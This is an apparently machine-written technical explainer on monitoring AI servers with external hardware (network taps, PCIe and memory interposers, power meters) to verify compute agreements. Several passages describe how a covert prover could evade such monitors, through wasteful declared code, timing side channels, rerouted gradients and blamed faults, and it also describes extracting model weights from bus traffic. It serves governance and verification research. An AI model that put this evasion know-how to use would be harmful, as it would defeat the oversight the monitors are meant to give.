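# Monitoring and attesting AI computation with external hardware, without the developer's cooperation

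## What is to be attested, and how an AI server is put together

Hardware monitoring of AI computation is a proposed way to find out what an AI server is computing by attaching devices to the server, its network links or its power supply. Most of the interest comes from AI governance. A regulator may want to know whether a data centre stayed under a limit on training, and two states that have signed an agreement may want to know the same about each other. The company that runs the model can hand over its logs, but its own software wrote them. With a device outside that software, the regulator or the other state can check the logs against separate measurements, or use the measurements alone if there are no logs.

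*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), describes six layers of checking that states could build. One uses security features inside the AI chip, and three rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence services). The other two use external devices, namely network taps, which copy the data that chips exchange, and analog sensors such as power meters. An advantage of these devices is that engineers could fit some versions to chips already in service. Baker and colleagues expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until much more research is done.

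Suppose a verifier, the party that wants to check, has used such a device to record activity on one server in somebody else's data centre for a month. The developer, the organisation that writes and runs the AI workload, has supplied no code, model or explanation. The verifier must now state in writing what the server did that month.

### What the verifier may want to claim

There are several things the verifier could try to write down, and they differ enormously in how much evidence they need. Roughly from weakest to strongest:

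1. The machine was active. A power meter nearly settles this. An eight-GPU server of the common type draws up to 10.2 kW, and a machine that sat idle all month did no large computation of any kind.
2. The machine did at most a given amount of computation. A ceiling exists before anyone attaches a device. By the peak figures that NVIDIA (2022) published for its H100 chip, one chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so eight of them can do at most about 7 × 10²⁰ in a day, or twice that with 8-bit numbers. Observation can only bring the ceiling down, by showing hours when the chips stood idle or waited for data.
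3. The machine ran training and not inference, or the reverse. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output; inference runs the model with those numbers fixed.
4. The machine ran only a declared model.

Baker and colleagues separate the last claim into two parts: the declared work happened as declared, and nothing undeclared happened alongside it. Checking the first part requires a declaration. If the developer has not made one, somebody else would have to supply it, or the verifier would have to recognise a publicly available model from its traffic. The second part is a negative claim, so one missed hour of monitoring or one unmonitored cable can leave it unproven.

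Counting chip-hours is one way to show that no violation took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier checks the register, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. An eight-GPU server has 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work fills 5,700 of them, the other 60 allow about 2 × 10²⁰ 16-bit operations at peak speed. This method works only if the declared work needed all 5,700 hours. A prover (the party under monitoring) can declare slow, wasteful code and use the spare time to run something else.

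A more modest goal is to monitor what leaves the cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap on every link between a cluster and the outside world. The taps make it hard to get results out from a covert workload, meaning computation that the prover runs and does not declare, but the paper acknowledges that they do not directly prevent the workload itself. That may be enough for some agreements, but a verifier should not certify that no undeclared computation took place when the evidence shows only that no undeclared results left the building.

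### One batch of data on its way through a server

Which of these claims a device can support depends on which data pass through its location. The user guide for NVIDIA's DGX H100, a familiar AI server, lists eight H100 accelerators (GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic), two Intel Xeon CPUs, 2 TB of host memory, eight data drives, four switch chips that join the GPUs, and ten network cards. NVIDIA's current Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company says is now in full production, is a whole rack with 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs.

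A batch of training text one million tokens long takes up 4 MB at four bytes per token. A token is a word or a fragment of one.

The batch starts on a drive, either in the server or on a storage network. A local drive in the DGX H100 connects to the CPU over PCIe, the standard point-to-point link between processors, accelerators and cards. The drive uses four lanes, a quarter of a full slot, so even at PCIe 5.0 speeds it could not exceed 16 GB/s in each direction.

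The CPU reads the file into host memory, the ordinary memory modules on the main board. Intel's data sheet for the Xeon 8480+, a close relative of this server's CPU, lists eight memory channels. Each channel makes 4.4 billion transfers per second when it holds two modules, as the channels here do. At eight bytes per transfer, the eight channels together give each CPU about 282 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

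The batch crosses PCIe from host memory to a GPU at up to 64 GB/s in each direction. At that rate, four megabytes take about 60 microseconds. A network card can also write the batch straight into a GPU's memory over PCIe, so a device that watches only the host's memory modules would miss it.

Once in the GPU, the batch sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM, with a bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s according to NVIDIA. No cable or slot lies between the processor and this memory. The chip also has a 50 MB cache of recently used data, which the processor can read without going to HBM, so even a perfect record of HBM traffic would miss some of the data the processor uses.

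GPUs that share a model exchange intermediate results over the scale-up network, the fast links within a server or rack, which in NVIDIA's machines is NVLink. Data for other servers leaves through a network card. The DGX H100 has one card per GPU for cluster traffic, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* gives the speed as 400 Gb/s, or 50 GB/s each way. Two more cards serve storage and management. The server also has a small management controller with its own 1 Gb/s network port, which is easy to overlook but fast enough to carry text.

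Here are the peak rates side by side, in GB/s, with both directions added together for links that have two:

| Link | DGX H100 | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU to host memory, per CPU | 282 | 1,200 |
| CPU to GPU | 128 per GPU (PCIe) | 1,800 per CPU, which serves two GPUs (NVLink-C2C) |
| GPU to HBM, per GPU | 3,350 | 19,200 |
| GPU to other GPUs, per GPU (NVLink) | 900 | 3,000 |
| GPU to other servers or racks, per GPU | 100 | 450 |

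The Rubin figures for HBM and NVLink come from the current product page. NVIDIA's earlier technical account of the platform gave 22 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink, so anyone sizing a monitoring device should check the figures again before ordering parts. The host-memory figure comes from that earlier account.

The table shows that an outside observer who taps NVLink or the GPU's own network card can see a smaller part of the data movement on Rubin than on the H100. HBM became nearly six times as fast, while NVLink and the network card gained less. Relative to HBM's bandwidth, NVLink's fell from 27% to 16% and the network card's from 3% to 2.3%. PCIe, which connects the CPU and GPU on the H100, can carry under 4% of what HBM can. The CPU-GPU link kept pace with HBM, gaining about sevenfold to reach 900 GB/s for each GPU when two share it equally.

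The path between CPU and GPU has also changed. In the DGX H100, commands and data from the CPU reach the GPU over PCIe, a public standard. In the NVL72, they travel over NVLink-C2C, NVIDIA's own connection between chips on one module. The NVL72 still has PCIe, in its sixth generation at 256 GB/s, but a PCIe tap would no longer catch the main traffic between CPU and GPU.

### Training and inference, as movements of data

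Training and inference load these links very differently, and Claim 3 depends on that difference. To show how large it is, this section uses an example model with 30 billion parameters at two bytes each, which takes up 60 GB and just fits in one H100.

In inference, the server receives a prompt of perhaps a few kilobytes. To produce each new token, the GPU has to read nearly the whole model from HBM, and reading 60 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes 18 milliseconds. One read can serve many conversations at once. With a hundred conversations, the GPU emits 400 bytes for each 60 GB it reads. If all eight GPUs do this, each with its own copy of the model, the server's total useful output is under 200 kB per second.

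In training, the GPUs run the batch forward through the model to get predictions, then work backward to find how each parameter should change. The resulting gradient has one number per parameter, so it takes up another 60 GB. When several servers train one model together, each on its own share of the text, they have to average their gradients before they update the model. Each server usually sends about twice the gradient's size, 120 GB, which takes 0.3 seconds over eight links of 50 GB/s. The arithmetic takes much longer. A million tokens need 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations, by the standard rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, and that takes about 22 seconds at the server's peak. The server therefore sends a little over 5 GB/s on average, tens of thousands of times the inference rate.

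*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group and an outside connection fast enough to carry inference tokens but too slow for training gradients. The verifier would need physical access but would never see any code.

The gap in traffic between training and inference is less reliable than the arithmetic implies. Large models now run across many GPUs even for inference. One common design, the mixture of experts, sends each token to a few specialised parts of the model, and NVIDIA describes it as dominated by traffic from every GPU to every other. A tap inside the group of GPUs that serves the model would therefore record heavy traffic in both cases, and the gap holds only at the edge of the group.

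A prover can also train with less traffic. If the servers in the example average their gradients after ten million tokens instead of one million, the rate falls to about 0.5 GB/s, though this makes the training somewhat less effective. If a model is small enough to train inside one server, no gradients leave the server. According to the paper, many methods of this kind are likely to be hard to make robust against a determined cheat, partly because of progress in distributed training.

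### Observing, challenging and attesting

Passive observation means copying or measuring signals without sending commands or altering traffic, and it does not involve the server's software. Examples include a current clamp on a power cable and an optical splitter on a network fibre.

An active challenge sends the server a request and checks the reply, and often how long it took. For example, the server might have to return randomly chosen blocks of memory within a set number of microseconds. A challenge can test for data that never cross a cable, but a program on the server has to answer it, and whoever controls the server's software has to agree to run that program. If the developer doesn't cooperate, there may be nobody who can agree.

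Attestation is a signed statement about a device or an observation that another party can check. The signature shows which key signed the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but cryptography cannot show whether the sensor was on the right cable. People often use the word for statements that recent AI chips, such as the H100, can sign about their own firmware and settings. This is part of confidential computing, a feature that isolates a workload from the rest of the machine. A chip's statement is only as reliable as the chip maker's design and keys, whereas an external device's statement depends on whoever built and guards the device. The external device need not reveal what it recorded, because it can publish a hash, a short fingerprint of the data, and leave the data with the prover.

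### Who has to help

A device on a server that works without the developer's cooperation still needs someone else's. Besides the developer, the parties involved are the operator, which owns or runs the machines; the chip maker, which knows how the links work and decides whether they encrypt their traffic; and the state, which can order any of the others to provide access and, in an arms-control setting, may itself be the prover.

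When a developer rents servers from a cloud company, the company can fit a power meter or network tap to its own equipment without the developer's help. When the developer owns the data centre, it is also the operator, so the device will be installed only if a law or contract requires it. What each party would have to supply depends on the link and its encryption.

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, distinguish unilateral verification, such as satellite images and espionage, from cooperative verification, in which the prover takes an active part. They consider unilateral verification of limited use for rules about computation, because one state cannot reliably learn in detail what another computes. A device on the server falls between the two, because the developer may provide no information, but someone has to let the verifier's equipment into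 the room and leave it plugged in.

### The prover who does not want to be found out

How good the evidence has to be depends on what the prover will risk. A monitor is useful only against a prover that would break the rules, but not openly, since one willing to break them openly could just cut the wires of any tap. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, a cryptography paper by Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, calls this kind of party a covert adversary, meaning one that will cheat in any way available, but only when detection is unlikely enough.

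The covert adversary stays honest as long as *qC* is greater than *G*, where *q* is the probability of detection, *C* is the penalty for getting caught and *G* is the gain from cheating. If the penalty is twenty times the gain, any detection rate above 5% is sufficient. A monitor can therefore be worth having even if it misses most violations, provided the penalty is real and the prover cannot tell in advance which violations it will miss.

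The model also lets the verifier rely on a small number of random checks. Suppose 1% of the prover's records are false and the verifier examines 300 at random. The chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This chance is practically the same whether the full set holds a hundred thousand records or a billion. The calculation assumes that checking a false record reveals it to be false, which is a large assumption for AI workloads.

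A covert adversary can improve its odds in two ways. It can build a copy of the monitoring set-up and rehearse in private, so that it tries only methods that have already worked. It can also hide behind faults. Sensors drift and memory bits flip, and a prover who can plausibly blame a mismatch on a broken cable has lowered *q* without touching the device. But if the verifier treats every glitch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse. The parties therefore need to measure the ordinary error rate before they rely on the device. They also need to agree beforehand who will examine what after an alarm, in what order, and at what point a fault stops being an acceptable explanation.

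## Choosing where to attach the device

A verifier who may attach one device to a server like the DGX H100 has about seven places to choose from. A device close to the GPUs can record more of the computation, but the links there are faster, the connectors are harder to reach, and an accident can stop the machine. Attaching a device at the edge of the building is much easier, but most of the data never reaches it.

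*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) examines positions inside the server, as part of a design that pairs each accelerator with a small processor that outsiders can audit. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya, 2026) analyses where network taps could go and what they would cost. Interposers come from hardware debugging, where engineers put a board between a component and its socket to read the signals between them. The percentages in this table are shares of the whole data centre's cost.

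| Position | Records | Misses | Passive? | What installation disturbs | Readiness and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card in a spare PCIe slot | Its own traffic, and GPU memory if the driver lets it read | Neighbours' traffic; whatever happens between two reads | No, it sends read requests | Little hardware, but the prover's software must change | Petrie and Aarne propose it; NVIDIA supports the reads |
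| PCIe interposer | Everything on one PCIe link | Other links, NVLink, work inside the chip | Yes, if it only copies the signal | Server off, card out; weaker signal afterwards | A debugging tool |
| Memory-module interposer | Reads and writes on one channel of host memory | GPU memory; data the CPU finds in its cache | Yes, if it only copies the signal | Server off; memory may have to run slower | A debugging tool |
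| Board management controller | Power, temperature, list of parts | The workload's data | No, it can also restart the server | The operator's means of managing the machine | A plug-in module in some servers |
| Optical splitter on a network link | Everything on one fibre link | Copper links; traffic that turns back before reaching it | Yes | Link down briefly; less light afterwards | Splitters are on sale; Cankaya estimates 0.2–1.5% for a full system on the compute network |
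| Gateway at the cluster boundary | Everything that enters or leaves | Everything that stays inside | Usually not, since it delays and rewrites traffic | Outside connection down briefly; a failure cuts the cluster off | A design; Cankaya estimates about 0.01% or less |
| Power meter | Current or power over time | All data | Yes | Nothing, for a clamp around a cable | Standard for racks and servers; harder for single chips |

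### Inside the server

A card can be installed in the spare slot without cutting or unplugging anything, but it can record little of the traffic between other components. In the PCI standard of the 1990s, cards shared one set of wires, so a card could pick up what the CPU sent to its neighbour. PCIe replaced the shared wires with separate links, each with exactly two ends. A slot's lanes run either to the CPU or to a switch chip. When the CPU sends data to a GPU through a switch, the switch reads the destination address and forwards the packet only through the GPU's port, so nothing reaches the spare slot. Data going from a network card to a GPU may pass through the switch without reaching the CPU.

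The card can still send requests of its own. PCIe devices can read memory elsewhere in the machine without going through the CPU (direct memory access), and NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read HBM this way. Petrie and Aarne suggest using this for monitoring, and note that each tray of an NVL72 rack has eight drive slots, some of which may be free. The verifier could then read the model's parameters and intermediate results directly, which no tap on a cable allows.

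However, this is an active challenge, so the prover's side has to help: the GPU's driver must open the memory to the card. The replies also pass through several components, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated prover could fake them. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode, as it stood when they wrote, blocks such reads altogether. (A card that uses CXL, a standard that adds cache-coherent memory access to PCIe's wiring, also receives some messages about host memory that it has cached.)

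To record another component's traffic, the device has to sit on that component's link. A PCIe interposer fits between a GPU card and its slot and copies the commands and data that pass through. This works for GPUs sold as ordinary cards, such as NVIDIA's H200 NVL. The GPUs in a DGX H100 are modules with a different connector, so the verifier would need either an interposer made for that connector or one placed between the PCIe switch and the CPU, which would miss traffic that passes between devices through the switch without reaching the CPU. A memory-module interposer can copy host memory traffic. The DGX H100 has 16 memory channels, so full coverage of host memory takes at least 16 interposers, and these don't record the GPU's reads and writes to its own high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

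The board management controller is the small computer that lets the operator check and restart a server remotely. In some servers it sits on a plug-in module, which makes it fairly easy to swap for a verifier's version. It already collects readings such as the board's power use. But it is off the main data path, and Petrie and Aarne think an attacker could more easily fake the data it receives. The operator also has reason to object, because whoever controls this module can switch the server off.

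Power meters can be attached at several levels. Baker and colleagues suggest putting electricity meters on the power distribution unit that feeds each server, mainly to count the hours its chips were active. Metering each chip precisely may require redesigning the server to fit a board between every chip and its power supply, which would mean thousands of boards. GPUs that come as cards are easier to meter individually. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a 2026 paper, describes a probe on the auxiliary power supply of a single H200 NVL that takes about 200,000 samples per second. The probe responds only to current that changes faster than about 34 times per second, so it cannot measure the steady draw, and without a voltage reading it cannot measure power. The paper also assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe, which in a real data centre would require locks,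 seals or a camera.

### Why taps on the chip's own links are so hard

A verifier would want to tap HBM and NVLink first because the fastest links carry the most informative data, but Baker and colleagues judge this very difficult for three reasons. The tap would have to replace or modify cutting-edge parts that move terabytes per second. NVLink is proprietary, so an outsider lacks the specification. HBM is inside the processor's package and has no connector to open.

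Baker and colleagues consider taps at the level of the server or higher easier, though still a substantial job. Network cards, switches and InfiniBand links (a type of network common in AI clusters) run at around 100 GB/s, their specifications are more open, and technicians can swap the parts. But taps this far out capture less of the computation. Baker and colleagues think they may work better as a supplement to re-execution, in which the verifier runs part of the declared work again and compares the results, than as a guarantee on their own.

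Of the parts that technicians can swap, Petrie and Aarne favor the network card. It sits on the main data path, so its readings are harder to fake than the management controller's, and Amazon already installs its own cards in NVL72 racks. However, the prover's whole computing job would depend on the verifier's card, so the card would be far from passive.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, from November 2024, estimates that engineers could design and test one version of such an auditable processor in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention five months later relies on power measurements and is still far from being a device on the main data path.

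### What a network tap misses at each level

Network engineers divide a data centre's traffic into two kinds. North-south traffic passes between the data centre and the outside world, and includes users' prompts, the model's answers and administrators' commands. East-west traffic stays inside the data centre. It travels on networks such as the storage network, which connects the servers to stored data, and the compute network, which connects GPUs to each other.

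In a typical cluster, servers connect to "leaf" switches, leaf switches connect to "spine" switches, and spine switches connect one group of servers to another. North-south traffic must pass through every level between the GPU and the cables that leave the building, so a tap at the edge catches all of it. East-west traffic can turn back at any level. Cankaya explains that a tap catches traffic on its own level and traffic heading further up, but misses traffic that stays below.

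| Tap on | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The building's outside links | Prompts, answers, administrators' commands | All internal traffic |
| The storage network | Datasets, model weights, saved checkpoints | Extra, undeclared use of a model that is already loaded |
| Links between groups of servers | Gradients that the groups share | Any job that fits inside one group |
| Links between leaf and spine switches | Traffic between servers on different leaf switches | Traffic that stays in one rack or under one leaf switch |
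| Copper links inside a rack | Exchanges between GPUs that share a model | Work inside a single chip |

Taps on the links between groups of accelerators miss jobs that run inside one group, and this problem is growing. Google's groups, called pods, can hold more than 9,000 of its TPU accelerators, and Cankaya notes that a whole frontier training run could finish inside one. NVIDIA plans a rack with 576 GPUs joined by copper, which Cankaya estimates could train a model as large as the frontier models of early 2026.

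This makes the edge more important. In principle a perfect tap there would be enough, because the prover has to get instructions in and results out. In practice the prover can hide some information in the timing of packets or in spare fields of their headers. Cankaya guesses that a strict gateway could limit these hidden channels to about 100 bits per second, and calls this guess the most important unknown about relying on edge taps alone. At that rate, sending out the 60 GB model from the earlier example would take about 150 years, but a two-kilobyte answer would take under three minutes. So even if the guess is right, a prover could still train a model in secret, keep it inside and occasionally ask it a question.

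### Splitting the light

The standard way to copy traffic from an optical fibre is a splitter, a small glass part that diverts a fixed share of the light into a second fibre. It has no electronics and adds practically no delay, but it takes some light from the live link, and fast links can tolerate little loss.

Engineers measure this loss in decibels (dB), so the losses along a link can be added together. A 400 Gb/s link over single-mode fibre, the type that data centres use for longer distances, can lose up to 2.7 dB from end to end if its connectors reflect a lot of light, and slightly more if they reflect little. By Cankaya's figures, four connectors lose 1.4 dB and 100 metres of fibre lose 0.04 dB. A splitter that diverts 10% of the light takes −10 log₁₀(0.9), or 0.46 dB, from the live link, plus up to 0.3 dB for imperfections and joints. Together these losses come to 2.2 dB, which leaves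 0.5 dB of the 2.7 dB allowance. Cankaya treats a tap as infeasible if less than that remains. Diverting 5% reduces the loss by about a quarter of a decibel, but gives the recorder only half as much light.

Cankaya concludes that taps on single-mode links between groups are feasible at either ratio. A live link over multimode fibre, a cheaper type for short distances, keeps working only with a 5% splitter and no patch panels, and Cankaya doubts that a recorder could use the diverted light. Replacing multimode equipment on one level of the network would cost about 1% of the data centre's price, or about 0.1% if the buyer specifies single-mode fibre from the start. At 1.6 Tb/s, the next step up for data-centre optics, the recorder will probably need an amplifier.

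The signal on a copper link cannot be split this way, so a tap has to receive it, turn it back into clean bits and send it on. One option is to modify the switch chip to copy traffic to a monitoring port, but only the switch's maker can do that. The other is to use a retimer, a chip that cleans up a signal partway along a cable, but its maker would have to add an output for the copy. Current retimers each add about 60 nanoseconds of delay. Cankaya expects either option to take at least a year before manufacturing could start.

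### Where all the data would go

Even if the copying works, storing all the traffic in one direction of one GPU's link could take about 180 drives of 30 TB each per day. A full-width PCIe 5.0 link has 16 lanes, each carrying 32 billion bits per second in each direction. Two bits in every 130 are overhead, which leaves about 63 GB/s, or 5.4 PB a day at full speed. Real links are idle much of the time, but if the verifier buys only enough storage for average traffic, the prover can overflow it on purpose. Designs therefore hash the traffic, sample it, or do both.

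Hashing makes the record small enough to fit on a cheap drive. If the device computes one 32-byte hash for every megabyte, 5.4 PB becomes about 174 GB. Speed isn't a serious obstacle either. Cankaya proposes FPGAs, chips whose circuits the buyer can configure. One hashing circuit handles about 34 Gb/s, so twelve can keep up with a 400 Gb/s network link. Those twelve circuits, plus the ones that separate headers from contents, take up less than a quarter of an FPGA that costs about $4,000. Stock exchanges have used FPGA-based taps for years to record trades, and the German exchange has disclosed that it runs dozens.

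Someone still has to keep the original data, because a hash is useful only if the prover can later produce exactly the same bits. This is practical for north-south traffic but not for the compute network. Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 GPUs serving a language model sends out about 96 MB/s of north-south traffic, or 8.3 TB a day. The prover could try to recompute the data when the verifier asks, but GPUs can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, and one wrong bit changes the whole hash.

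The remaining option is to sample the traffic. Cankaya suggests putting splitters on every link between groups and feeding them into an optical switch, which connects one randomly chosen link at a time to the recorder. Because every link has a splitter, the prover cannot tell which one the recorder is reading. In Cankaya's example, a group's outside compute links can carry 204.8 Tb/s, and the recorder takes 0.01% of that. At full load, this is still about 220 TB a day if the verifier keeps it all.

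As with the 300 random records earlier, a small sample can be enough. If a device on the PCIe link records one second in every 10,000, it stores about nine seconds of traffic a day, or roughly half a terabyte. A covert job that runs for one hour a day would appear in about eleven of the seconds recorded over a month. The verifier would still have to recognise that traffic as undeclared work.

### What it would cost

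Hashing traffic at the edge would cost very little compared with the data centre itself. Each token leaves the group in about 250 bytes, nearly all of which is formatting that the software adds around a single word. Cankaya estimates about 600 Gb/s for 200,000 GPUs. Cankaya had no measurements of real edge traffic, which could be much heavier, so the budget allows for a hundred times as much. Hashing all of that would take around 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, for $885,000. xAI's Colossus 1, a data centre of this size, cost about $9.3 billion. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration version of its gateway would cost roughly as much as employing a small team for a few months.

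Storage taps cost more because every byte has to be hashed at high speed when a model loads. Cankaya estimates their cost at 0.3–0.5% of the data centre's cost in one passage and 0.6–0.75% in another. The listed parts total $35,000–60,000 for a group of 256 GPUs worth $12 million, which supports the lower range. The estimate assumes that the prover avoids running all its storage links at full speed at the same time.

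For the compute network, the sampling arrangement costs about $25,000 per group, or 0.2%, and adding taps at deeper levels raises this to as much as 1.5%. Supply may be more of a constraint than money. Epoch AI, a research institute, counts 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide. At one optical switch per 256 GPUs, these would need nearly 59,000 switches, and manufacturers made about 10,000 in 2023.

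These figures cover only parts. They leave out the inspections, seals and cameras that stop someone from running a second cable around the tap, and those could easily cost more than an edge tap.

### Signs of a bad placement

Problems usually appear first in the link. A splitter that takes too much light causes errors. The receiver corrects them until there are too many, and then the link drops out. An overloaded PCIe link may fall back to a lower speed or use fewer lanes. A memory module behind a poor interposer may report corrected errors or fail to start.

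The average link is a poor guide to whether taps will cause failures. Cankaya points to measurements from Meta's data centres, where the amount of light reaching receivers varies widely, with a long tail of weak links. An extra loss of half a decibel would make some of those weak links fail, and even a brief dropout can interrupt a training job that depends on every GPU. Large clusters also fail often without taps. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. A single failure after installation is therefore weak evidence that a tap caused it, so the verifier and operator need error counts for the same links from before and after installation.

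A tap can also work perfectly but be in the wrong place, in which case the traffic it measures won't match what the training should produce. In the earlier training example, each server sends about 120 GB for every update of the model. If the taps count only 60 GB, half the gradients may be travelling over another route, perhaps through the cards meant for storage. Some data centres run several kinds of traffic through shared switches, which makes such detours easy, and Cankaya recommends placing more than one tap along a path to catch them. The shortfall may also have an innocent explanation, such as the developer compressing the gradients or the installer missing a fibre. Many 400 Gb/s links spread their data over four fibres in each direction, so a splitter on only one of them captures a quarter of the bits, scattered through every message.

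Comparing the taps with a power meter catches other mistakes. If the taps record heavy training traffic while the meter shows an idle server, the server probably has an unmetered power cable. If the server draws close to its full 10.2 kW all day and the taps record almost nothing, the GPUs are running a job whose traffic stays inside the server. The job may be a legitimate one that fits on eight GPUs, but the verifier cannot tell from a network tap whether it is.

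## Reading traffic on PCIe links and memory buses

To learn more about a job that stays inside one server, the verifier has to read the traffic between the server's parts. Interposers on the PCIe links and in the host memory slots can do this if the signals aren't encrypted. Engineers and security researchers have already recorded both kinds of traffic, mostly to design better caches or to show that a thief could copy a neural network.

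### What crosses a PCIe link

PCIe devices exchange packets. Each packet starts with a header that gives its type and length, and many also carry data. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) recorded traffic on the link between a CPU and a GPU. Their paper, *Hermes Attack*, describes headers of 16 bytes followed by up to 512 bytes of data.

A device writes by sending one packet with an address and the data to store there. It reads by sending a request with an address and a tag, a number that identifies the request. The other device replies with one or more completion packets, which contain the same tag and the data. A completion doesn't repeat the full address, so an interposer has to capture both the request and the reply to determine which part of memory the data came from.

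When the CPU has work for the GPU, it writes a short notice to the GPU, which then reads its commands from host memory. Some commands move data, such as the model's parameters, the input, and the programs the GPU will run, which NVIDIA calls kernels. One layer of a neural network may need several kernels. Other commands launch a kernel and include the addresses of its code and the data it will use. When the kernels finish, the results go back to host memory. On an unencrypted link, an interposer can copy all of this, including the kernel code.

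Most packets are useless to an observer. When Zhu and colleagues ran one image through a small model that recognises handwritten digits, one of their GPUs received about 1.08 million packets. These held 216 launch commands and 25,680 commands that moved data. Only about 20,000 packets, or 2%, helped to reconstruct the model, and the rest were probably for set-up and synchronisation.

A recorder can save space by keeping only the headers, which still show the size, direction, time and often the address of each transfer. At full PCIe 5.0 speed, with 512 bytes of data per packet, the headers come to about 1.9 GB/s, compared with 63 GB/s for complete packets.

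The parameters and most of the kernel code cross the link when the software loads the model, so a recording device attached later will miss them. After loading, the link carries mainly prompts, answers and launch commands. There may be fewer launch commands than kernels, because a feature called CUDA Graphs lets the CPU start a prepared sequence of kernels with one request.

### What crosses a memory bus

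The bus between a CPU and a memory module has separate wires for commands and for data. A memory chip stores data in banks, each a grid of rows and columns. To read, the CPU's memory controller sends an "activate" command that opens one row of a bank, then a read command with a column number. The module then sends back 64 bytes on the data wires. A write works the same way, except that the controller sends the data to the module.

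Later commands to an open row give only the bank and the column, so the interposer has to track which row is open in every bank. If it misses an activate command, it will assign every access in that bank to the wrong row until the next activate command arrives.

These commands don't identify the program or device behind an access, so a request from a web server looks the same as one from a training script or a network card. The bus also doesn't carry accesses that the CPU serves from its own cache.

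A record of memory traffic would be large even if it left out the data being read or written. At 4.4 billion transfers per second, one memory channel can carry 550 million 64-byte accesses per second. If the recorder used eight bytes to store the time, address and direction of each access, it would write 4.4 GB/s per channel, or about 70 GB/s for the 16 channels of a DGX H100.

The verifier gets limited information from reading host memory traffic. Host memory holds incoming text, outgoing answers, the CPU's own programs, and checkpoints on their way to storage, but the GPU's arithmetic uses HBM and leaves little trace in host memory.

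### Boards that recorded memory traffic

IBM built a recorder of this kind around 2000 to find out how future servers would behave with much larger caches. *MemorIES* (Nanda, Mak and colleagues, 2000) describes a board that plugged into the memory bus of an IBM server with up to 12 processors and ran at the bus's full speed of 100 MHz. The board had seven FPGAs and 1 GB of memory. Each transaction on this older type of bus carried the number of the processor that made it, which an interposer on a modern memory module doesn't receive.

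MemorIES mostly counted events and discarded the details. It had more than 400 counters, each large enough to count over 30 hours of typical traffic. It could also store up to a billion individual bus references, enough for about two minutes of traffic.

During a database benchmark that ran for several hours, the long counts showed that the rate of cache misses jumped about every five minutes. With a separate software tool, the team linked the jumps to a fault in how the operating system logged changes to files. Most recordings at the time covered 20 to 60 million references, or a few seconds, and could easily have fallen between two jumps, which were about two billion references apart. A verifier looking for hourly checkpoints or a covert job at night could miss them in the same way, so it is better to scatter the recorded seconds across the month than to record them all at once.

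Nanda and colleagues call the board passive, but it could have delayed the server. Its memory could handle only 42% of the bus's maximum traffic, and buffers absorbed short bursts above that. If the buffers had filled up, the board would have signaled a retry on the bus. This never happened in several months of laboratory use, when the load stayed between 2% and 20%, but no one there was trying to overload the board. A strictly passive interposer cannot make the bus wait, so it would lose records under the same overload.

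HMTT, a later research project in China, moved the recorder to an ordinary memory slot. *HMTT* (2011) describes a simplified circuit for decoding the commands, large buffers for bursts, and compression before the trace goes to a set of disks. According to *HMTT Design*, the board outputs the address and time of each access and whether it was a read or a write, but not the data.

The project's web pages show how the board developed as memory became faster:

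- *HMTT v1* lists a board that ran at 100 MHz, handled up to 8 GB of memory and sent out 1 Gb/s.
- *HMTT v3* lists up to 512 GB of memory and 8 Gb/s of output. It worked properly at 800 million transfers per second and partly at 1.6 billion. At full output, its 5 TB of disk space would last under an hour and a half.
- The fourth version came out in 2018, and *Latest News* reports the first sale of a card to a large technology company in 2020.

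The memory in a DGX H100 runs at more than five times the speed at which the third version of HMTT worked properly. An interposer for such a server may still be possible, since companies sell test equipment for each new generation of memory, but the HMTT results don't show that a permanent one would work.

HMTT also required changes to the machine it recorded. Programs use virtual addresses, which the operating system maps to physical memory through page tables. The HMTT team added a small patch to the operating system to report each change to these tables, so that they could tell which program made each access. *HMTT*, the toolkit's overview page, reports that this added under 1% more memory references and about 1% more running time. To record accesses that the caches normally handle, the team had to switch off the caches, which slowed the machine by a factor of 10 to 100.

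Vigilare and KI-Mon, two academic monitors from the early 2010s, watched bus traffic for tampering with the operating system's kernel, its central program (unrelated to a GPU kernel). The kernel's code should stay the same after the machine starts, so any write to its addresses is suspicious, whatever the data mean. Watching the bus also catches a change that an attacker makes and quickly undoes, which a periodic scan of memory could miss. KI-Mon also monitored kernel data that may legitimately change, which requires rules for which changes are allowed.

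The model's parameters on an inference server are a similar fixed region, but once the model has loaded, the GPU uses the copy in HBM. An interposer on the host's memory cannot detect changes to that copy.

### Neural networks recovered from bus traffic

Zhu and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration of how much PCIe traffic contains when they used a commercial PCIe analyser to recover three complete image-recognition models, including every parameter. The models had about 270,000 to 15 million parameters, and the team repeated the test on three consumer GPUs. On 10,000 test images, the copies had the same accuracy as the originals (98.25%, 93.59% and 91.45%). The team recorded traffic while each model processed a single image, and the reconstruction then took 5 to 17 minutes.

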